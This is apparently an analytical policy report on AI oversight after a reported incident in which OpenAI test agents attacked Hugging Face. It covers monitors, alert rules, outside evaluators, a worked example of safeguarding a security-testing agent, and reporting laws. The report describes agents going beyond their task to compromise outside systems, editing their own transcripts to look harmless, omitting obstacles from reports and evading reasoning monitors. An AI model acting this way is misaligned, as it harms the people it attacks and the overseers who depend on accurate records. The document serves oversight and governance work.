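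Outside coverage focused on this failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) goes further. That description fits the June alert well but doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much an alignment failure as a security failure.

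A misuse team could fail in the same way. If a classifier flags a suspicious customer but the person on duty can't suspend the account, or doesn't know when to, a more accurate classifier won't help much.

#### Too much material

The attack was difficult to understand afterwards because most transcripts were extremely long, many of them millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them, spending about $400,000 in computing credits over six days. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. In one case, an AI reviewer failed to make clear that another agent had acted maliciously. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers were partly relying on a participant to review the evidence.

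But there is little sign that volume delayed the discovery. The agents' heavy traffic helped to expose them when it knocked out the internal service on 4 July. Anthropic later searched much more material than OpenAI's investigators had. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic says that an automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic knew of by then, one more than it had reported in July, but no others as serious. Such screening can miss cases, but it evidently could have been done before the breaches came to light.

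#### A misleading record

Of the causes of late detection, unreliable records are the most closely related to models being harder to observe, because organisational changes alone wouldn't make the evidence trustworthy. Agents tried to create misleading records in two of these incidents. In AISI's test, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after its code proposal was challenged in public. But AISI caught it through network traffic, and the altered transcripts at OpenAI don't appear to have fooled any monitor running at the time.

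A record of a model's reasoning can also mislead when the model is honest but mistaken. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Its reasoning could therefore describe a break-in as part of the exercise. A monitor that checked whether the system was real would be more likely to catch the break-in than one that looked for harmful intent, which might find none.

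The published evidence suggests that these incidents were noticed late mainly because organisations weren't looking or didn't act on what they saw. More capable models made those failures more harmful, since weaker agents could not have carried out these attacks. But the table, like the reports on customer misuse, includes only what someone eventually noticed, so it can't show how often agents leave no useful trace.

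### Whether OpenAI's production safeguards would have helped

The tests differed from ordinary customer use in ways that made an incident more likely. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran models without the cyber safeguards that customers face. OpenAI also gave some agents far more reasoning time than its products allow, and found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to use the message board.

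OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. It bases this on three kinds of retrospective evidence:

- The classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym.
- In a new test, agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its previous level when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its coding product, Codex.
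- A second model that reviews risky actions in Codex before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

The classifier result is the least surprising, because ExploitGym asks for working attacks, and a classifier that blocks such requests would have stopped much of the test itself. Wijk and colleagues also thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not investigate this. But blocking nearly all offensive work doesn't show that a safeguard can tell when an agent goes beyond its permitted task. OpenAI needs that ability for vetted customers, because it lifts many of the blocks for them.

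The Codex results are more relevant to that problem, but OpenAI calls them preliminary and doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often the reviewing model flagged harmless actions. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave some risk when many agents run at once. If 1,000 agents would otherwise have gone out of bounds, ten still might, and in July one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join in. Presumably fewer would have joined under the production instructions, so the safeguards would probably have made an attack on this scale much less likely, but they might not have prevented it entirely.

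OpenAI also says that its new reasoning monitor, which it was not using on these tests in July, would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the incident, and again gives no false-alarm rate. The company had also received a warning two weeks before the attack, so an extra alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test.

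### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI therefore changed both what it monitors and how its staff must respond to alerts, according to its August report. It has extended its reasoning monitors to the training and testing of frontier models, and wants them eventually to cover all work in which a model can use tools. The monitors check a model's actions as well as its reasoning for signs such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards.

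OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. At any hour, the most serious alerts go to someone on call who can end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, responders had confirmed that the agents were communicating in an unexpected way and still let them continue.

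When OpenAI published the report, it was still developing a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds, and tools for halting a whole class of tests at once. It was also putting sensors on individual machines and setting up decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. These measures don't depend on a model's written reasoning, so they should still work when the model writes little of it.

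If the monitors raise many false alarms, the 30-minute rule will force researchers to interrupt legitimate work or clear each alert quickly. Under that pressure, staff may start dismissing alerts too readily. OpenAI could test for this by staging harmless incidents and recording how long its teams take to pause the work.

OpenAI's estimate of more than a day's warning from reasoning monitors is based on the July incident, in which the agents wrote frankly about their plans. Eight days after publishing the report, OpenAI released Astra, whose reasoning is less revealing, so the same monitors might give less warning of a similar attack.

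## What governance teams can do

OpenAI could make its August changes alone because it owned the agents, the records and the machines. When a customer misuses a model, the evidence and the power to act are divided among several organisations.

| Team | What it can see | What it must obtain from others | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Accounts, requests, answers, proposed tool calls and written reasoning, as far as its contracts allow | Proof of permission from customers; reports from victims and other providers | Which models to release, what to block, whom to vet, when to stop a run or close an account |
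| Organisation that uses a model | Its own staff, systems and permissions, and every tool call its software carries out | Retention terms, safety alerts and notice of model changes | What an agent may touch, who reviews its work, when it must stop |
| Public authority | Company filings, incident reports and its own test results | Access to models, reasoning and internal records | What companies must document and report, and the penalties if they don't |

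### A minimum level before release

According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the 2025 position paper on written reasoning asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and limitations in system cards, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI has gone a long way towards meeting the first two requests but has made only a vague promise on the third.

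The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's promise to "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI didn't specify the limit or the test that would measure it. Eleven weeks after Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. OpenAI presumably judged that this decline stayed within the limit, but outsiders couldn't check. The exception also lets OpenAI decide what counts as a new way of demonstrating good behaviour.

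To make the promise checkable, OpenAI would have to name the tests, the monitor, the length of reasoning and the minimum score before it trains the next model. It would also have to say how it will account for sampling error. Suppose the rule is that a monitor must catch at least 80% of harmful runs, with a false-positive rate of no more than 1%, and the company tests it on 200 harmful runs. If the monitor catches exactly 160, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. The monitor would have to catch about 170 for the bottom of that range to reach 80%. A company that decides how to treat the margin of error only after seeing the results will be tempted to choose whichever interpretation lets it release the model.

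A minimum for written reasoning mostly protects against misbehaving models. For misuse, a company needs a separate minimum for how many harmful customers its whole system catches, including classifiers and account review. Anthropic has come closest to setting one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the company, Anthropic is holding back new frontier releases until its misuse classifiers improve. That condition is more relevant to a misuse team than anything OpenAI has promised about reasoning, but without a stated threshold, Anthropic can declare the classifiers good enough whenever it wants to sell the next model.

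Setting a minimum monitorability score seems sensible, but choosing the number is a matter of judgement because nobody has published data linking these scores to the harm that gets past a monitor. A rigid rule could also backfire. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for frontier developers, treats lost legibility as one consideration among many, even when a change makes a model's reasoning much less legible for a slight gain in capability. For example, process supervision, which rewards a model for good individual steps, might make models safer even though training on the reasoning makes that reasoning weaker evidence.

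### Limits that several companies share

A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose customers to one that doesn't. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, therefore argued after Astra's release that everyone has an interest in "shared bounds for monitorability", The Stack reports.

Pachocki made a related proposal on 22 November. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he wants developers to agree on a limit to their models' capabilities and on what they must demonstrate before exceeding it. For example, they could have to demonstrate a working alternative to monitors that read a model's reasoning. The essay announced no agreement, and no limit is in force.

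One measure Pachocki suggests for the ceiling is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the cross-entropy loss:

perplexity = e^loss

On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2. He doesn't know which capabilities, and he isn't proposing that range as the ceiling.

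Perplexity measures capability rather than monitorability, but a ceiling on capability might still slow the loss of monitorability, because models that predict text better can also do more without writing out their reasoning. Exame points out that each laboratory measures perplexity on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity score from initial training. A company could therefore respect the ceiling and still sell a much more capable model. Pachocki accepts that the industry would need several measures and common testing standards.

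Redwood Research proposes a more direct measure, opaque serial depth, which is roughly how many consecutive computation steps a model can take before it has to write something legible. Recurrent depth increases it. Redwood wants outside evaluators to verify each company's figures for every model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. The evaluators wouldn't need to see the designs. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false claims.

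How formal such limits need to be depends on what they cost. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the policy institute IAPS, considers voluntary agreements, domestic law and international agreements, and ties the choice among them to the "monitorability tax", the added cost of keeping reasoning legible. A voluntary agreement might hold if legible reasoning adds 2% to a company's costs, but if it adds 50%, every member would have a strong reason to leave the agreement. IAPS recommends better monitorability tests whatever the size of the tax, which is good advice because nobody can estimate the tax without them.

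Competitors who agree to limit their products may also break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk in light of the industry's calls for a slower pace. A government limit on monitorability would be legally safer than one negotiated among rivals, but would probably take longer.

### Retesting monitors and stopping work

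Of the measures open to AI companies, retesting monitors with every new model has the strongest evidence behind it, because earlier results failed to hold for newer models in three cases. AISI's monitor missed far more of Astra's violations when it could read the model's reasoning, OpenAI was confident about controllability only until Astra, and GPT-6.2 was less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor.

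The retest can start with the existing monitors, since those will be running on release day. If the new model's written reasoning no longer improves their results, the company can give more weight to tool calls and account history. The company could extend the retest to misuse by paying testers to pose as customers.

AISI's researchers give similar advice about oversight in general. Taylor's summary of *Loss of Oversight* recommends measuring how oversight changes, preserving what works now and investing in fallbacks. In his personal view, today's oversight is "pretty decent" because people can usually catch a model that deliberately misbehaves, but conditions may be unusually easy now. This is a reason to work on fallbacks early, while reasoning monitors are still good enough to check them against.

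OpenAI's missed warning in June is good evidence for giving the people who receive alerts the power to stop work, though OpenAI has published no results on how well its new arrangements work. OpenAI also requires new Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees can use them, and then restricts their use for a period.

For customer traffic, a company can let monitors take steps that are easy to reverse and leave other steps to people. Suppose a monitor pauses 100 runs a day for 20 minutes each, and 95 of them are harmless. Honest customers lose about 32 hours a day in total, which is annoying but tolerable for a large provider. If the monitor closed those accounts instead, 95 honest customers would lose their service. Vetting customers can help the company choose a suitable response. An unknown customer who asks for a working attack might be blocked immediately, while an approved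 security firm gets a pause and a phone call. Where to draw these lines is a matter of judgement, because companies publish little about the harm caused by wrongly stopping defenders.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers usually receive a model for a short time and see only what its developer sends them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the model's raw reasoning, but a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the published text. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, can examine its code, monitors and internal records.

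There is some evidence that outside review works. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had missed or not yet fixed, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

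OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what it had removed. Some secrecy is reasonable, because describing a gap in a monitor helps anyone who wants to exploit it. That reason mostly disappears once an outsider has confirmed that the gap is fixed. It would be fair to give the full report to a public authority immediately and publish the technical findings after the fix, though no one has tested whether companies would accept this arrangement.

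OpenAI announced four longer assessments in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments:

- Apollo Research examines whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire analyses models during training.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
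- Transluce reviews OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps.

The terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, who will examine, among other questions, whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is an improvement on the summer pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assignment.

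In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

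These limits would have mattered in July, because the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew things that aren't in any model checkpoint or source code. Their messages to one another would be the best record of why they let it continue.

The assignments also all concern models' conduct, so customer misuse would need a different assessor. That assessor could search a random sample of unflagged traffic for misuse the company missed. This would be the most direct evidence available about undetected misuse, but it would mean reviewing traffic written almost entirely by honest customers. To limit the intrusion, the assessor could review only accounts whose contracts allow it, and automated systems could read the traffic first. A company could also assign part of the work to its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that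 models can cause harm before release through misuse by insiders, theft or their own actions, and outside testers who arrive just before a launch would miss that harm.

### A firm that lets an agent test its security

An organisation that uses a model knows better than the provider what its agent is supposed to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) says classifiers and user monitoring may also suit companies that build on someone else's model.

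Suppose the accounting firm from the earlier examples has an agent attack a test copy of its client portal every Thursday night, before the Friday release. The agent runs on the firm's machines and calls the model through an API. The firm's owner has approved the work in writing, and the provider has approved the firm for trusted access.

#### Scope and permissions

The firm's instructions list the test portal's address and state that everything not on the list is out of scope. There is good evidence for including the second instruction. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports AISI's finding that Astra completed a simulated attack on an outside party in 29.2% of runs, often after recognising the limits of its task. The rate fell substantially when AISI told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope.

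An instruction only makes a violation less likely, so the firm's network also blocks the agent from every address except the test portal and the provider's API. The agent has its own account, which can access only a test copy of the portal filled with invented clients. METR and Redwood found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex agents to act with their users' full permissions, and the damage from such a flaw depends on what those permissions are. An agent using the firm administrator's login could reach every client's tax records.

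The agent's API key is separate from the one the firm's programmers use. It expires every Friday morning, so a stolen key would work for a week at most. The firm also attaches a safety identifier for whoever started the run.

#### Logs

A small program between the agent and its tools records every proposed call, the result, the time, the model version and the person responsible. If an overnight run makes 2,000 calls and each record takes 5 kilobytes, the log is 10 megabytes, and a year of weekly runs takes up about half a gigabyte. Complete logs may be impractical for a bank with thousands of agents, but a firm of this size can reasonably be expected to keep them.

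The agent can't write to the log, because agents altered some of their own records in the July incidents. The firm also doesn't treat the agent's report as a record of what happened. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work (quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For example, an agent might report that the login page is secure without mentioning that it couldn't load half the page.

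The firm keeps the log for a year because a break-in can come to light long after the provider's usual 30-day retention period. The log also lists the portal's weak points, so only two people can read it, and the firm deletes working attacks once it has repaired the flaws. The one-year period is a judgement; the EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, though a tool for testing one's own portal would not normally count as high-risk.

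The firm also has to choose its retention terms with the provider. Ordinary 30-day storage is acceptable because the test portal contains invented clients and the firm repairs most flaws within days. It might not be if the agent worked on real tax returns.

#### Reviewers and stop conditions

Reading all 2,000 calls at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours. The firm therefore uses simple rules to pick out calls that touch user accounts, stored passwords or anything outside the portal, and adds a random sample of the rest. If that leaves 40 calls, the review takes 20 minutes. The firm names one reviewer and a deputy, neither of whom wrote the agent's instructions. The reviewer signs off before Friday's release.

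Nobody is awake to watch the run on Thursday night, so the program ends it and cancels the key if:

- the agent tries to reach an address that isn't on the list;
- it finds or uses a password that the firm didn't give it;
- the log stops recording;
- the provider sends a safety alert about the run;
- the run passes its limit of six hours or 3,000 calls.

Only the reviewer or the deputy can restart the agent after a stop. Some stops will be false alarms. For instance, the agent might follow a harmless link to a public help page, and the firm would lose a night's testing. That is far less serious than the agent spending a weekend inside another company's network before anyone notices.

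The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but the case for automatic stops is stronger. In AISI's July incident, staff ended the runs within an hour of an alert. A firm without a night shift couldn't rely on people to respond that quickly overnight.

#### A new model version

The firm asks the provider to notify it before the model changes, and its software specifies an exact model version where the provider allows it. When GPT-6.2 replaces GPT-6 Astra, the reviewer's approval lapses. The new model has stricter limits on security work, so the Thursday test might do less than before without anyone noticing. The firm might also need separate approval to restore the old settings.

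Before the next real test, the firm runs the new version of the agent 20 times on a copy with five planted flaws and a decoy server that the instructions mark as out of scope. It counts how many flaws the agent finds and checks whether its report matches the log and whether it touches the decoy. Even if the agent leaves the decoy alone in all 20 runs, the true rate at which it touches out-of-scope servers could be as high as about 14%, so the firm keeps its network blocks. The test is good at revealing a large change for the worse and is easy to repeat.

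### What the law requires

Public authorities decide what companies must document and report. Existing rules cover documentation and reporting much more fully than how well a company must monitor its customers. The table lists the main duties for developers of the most capable models as of December 2026.

| Law | Status | Documentation | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office by the time it goes on the market | Without undue delay under the Act. Under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
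| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, a transparency report with each new frontier model, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework | 72 hours |

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* also lists Illinois' SB 315 among the transparency bills Anthropic has backed. A compliance team should check the bill's status and deadlines in the state's own record rather than assume they match California's.

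Only the EU's rules directly address the loss of legible reasoning. A company that signs the Code must tell the AI Office about developments that could change how well its own or other companies' safety measures work. The Code gives the example of a model whose chain of thought has become less legible to humans. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, so its report on Astra should cover the decline. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

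The AI Office also receives reports by outside evaluators and, as TNW notes, five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can show an official what a test looks like, but they reveal little about rare behaviour. If a model does something suspicious in 5% of runs, five samples have only about a 23% chance of including it. The Code is more useful where it asks companies to give independent evaluators access to a released model, including its chain of thought when available.

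The Stack suggests that Astra's lower monitorability may be an obstacle for organisations in the EU, and cites the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques and its logging rules for high-risk systems. Neither provision seems to cover monitorability. The ban concerns systems that manipulate people, and the logging rules require a record of what a system did, not legible reasoning. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

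California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Using a model to rob a small accounting firm falls well below that threshold. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU's five-day category is broader and may well cover a campaign such as GTG-1002's.

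In all three jurisdictions, the deadline for reporting an incident is counted from when the company learns about it. A provider that takes three months to notice a break-in and reports it the next day has met every deadline, and a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. The laws therefore encourage prompt disclosure but do little by themselves to encourage prompt detection.

Companies can also treat the documents as a formality. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from the scaling policy it actually follows. He expects that a company determined to game a required risk report could do so. Authorities have other powers if filings prove unreliable. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80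 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal records that it would not put in a transparency report, but only after something has gone wrong.

To test a model before release, an authority needs enough time and the right version of the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its safeguards for GPT-5.5 in response to a problem and that AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. OpenAI said its own testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. An authority that can't delay a release has to accept such an assurance, however skilled its testers are.

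### Amodei's proposal and the missing duty

The United States has no federal law that fills these gaps. LawAI argues that officials rely on powers that weren't designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the companies affected. The proposed FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to judge whether the largest developers have adequate plans for reducing catastrophic risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because best practice changes quickly. That is an advantage for monitoring, where a rule written in 2025 that relied on models' written reasoning might already need revision.

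On 30 November, Amodei published the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", which outlines possible federal legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests, with the government able to block a release, and embedded evaluators. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. States could set stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

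The power to block a release would help most against misuse. In a case like GPT-5.5's, the authority could require the company to wait until testers had checked the final safeguards. The waiting period would help less, because it restricts how a company uses a model in its own research but doesn't delay sales to customers.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says the proposal's waiting periods are too short and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval could end up authorizing continued risk. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's article that the plan gives a regulator great power without saying who would check it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals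 but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them, because the one federal bill it has supported contained none of them.

Bullock questions Anthropic's sincerity, but Congress could adopt good rules even from an insincere source. Westover and Sheffield raise a harder problem, but it applies less to misuse than to a model's future behaviour. Testers can measure today whether a classifier stops known attacks, and an authority can refuse a release if it doesn't.

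None of these proposals, as reported, would require companies to disclose how quickly they detect misuse. An authority could ask each large provider for its detection times for every serious case and every model. It could also ask for false-alarm rates, so that companies don't improve their detection times by blocking more defenders. The authority would need dates and categories but not customers' text, which avoids most of the privacy problem, and it could keep the detailed figures confidential so that attackers don't learn which model is monitored least well. This idea rests on judgement, and the figures would omit every case that nobody noticed. But providers already hold most of the dates, so starting would take little work.
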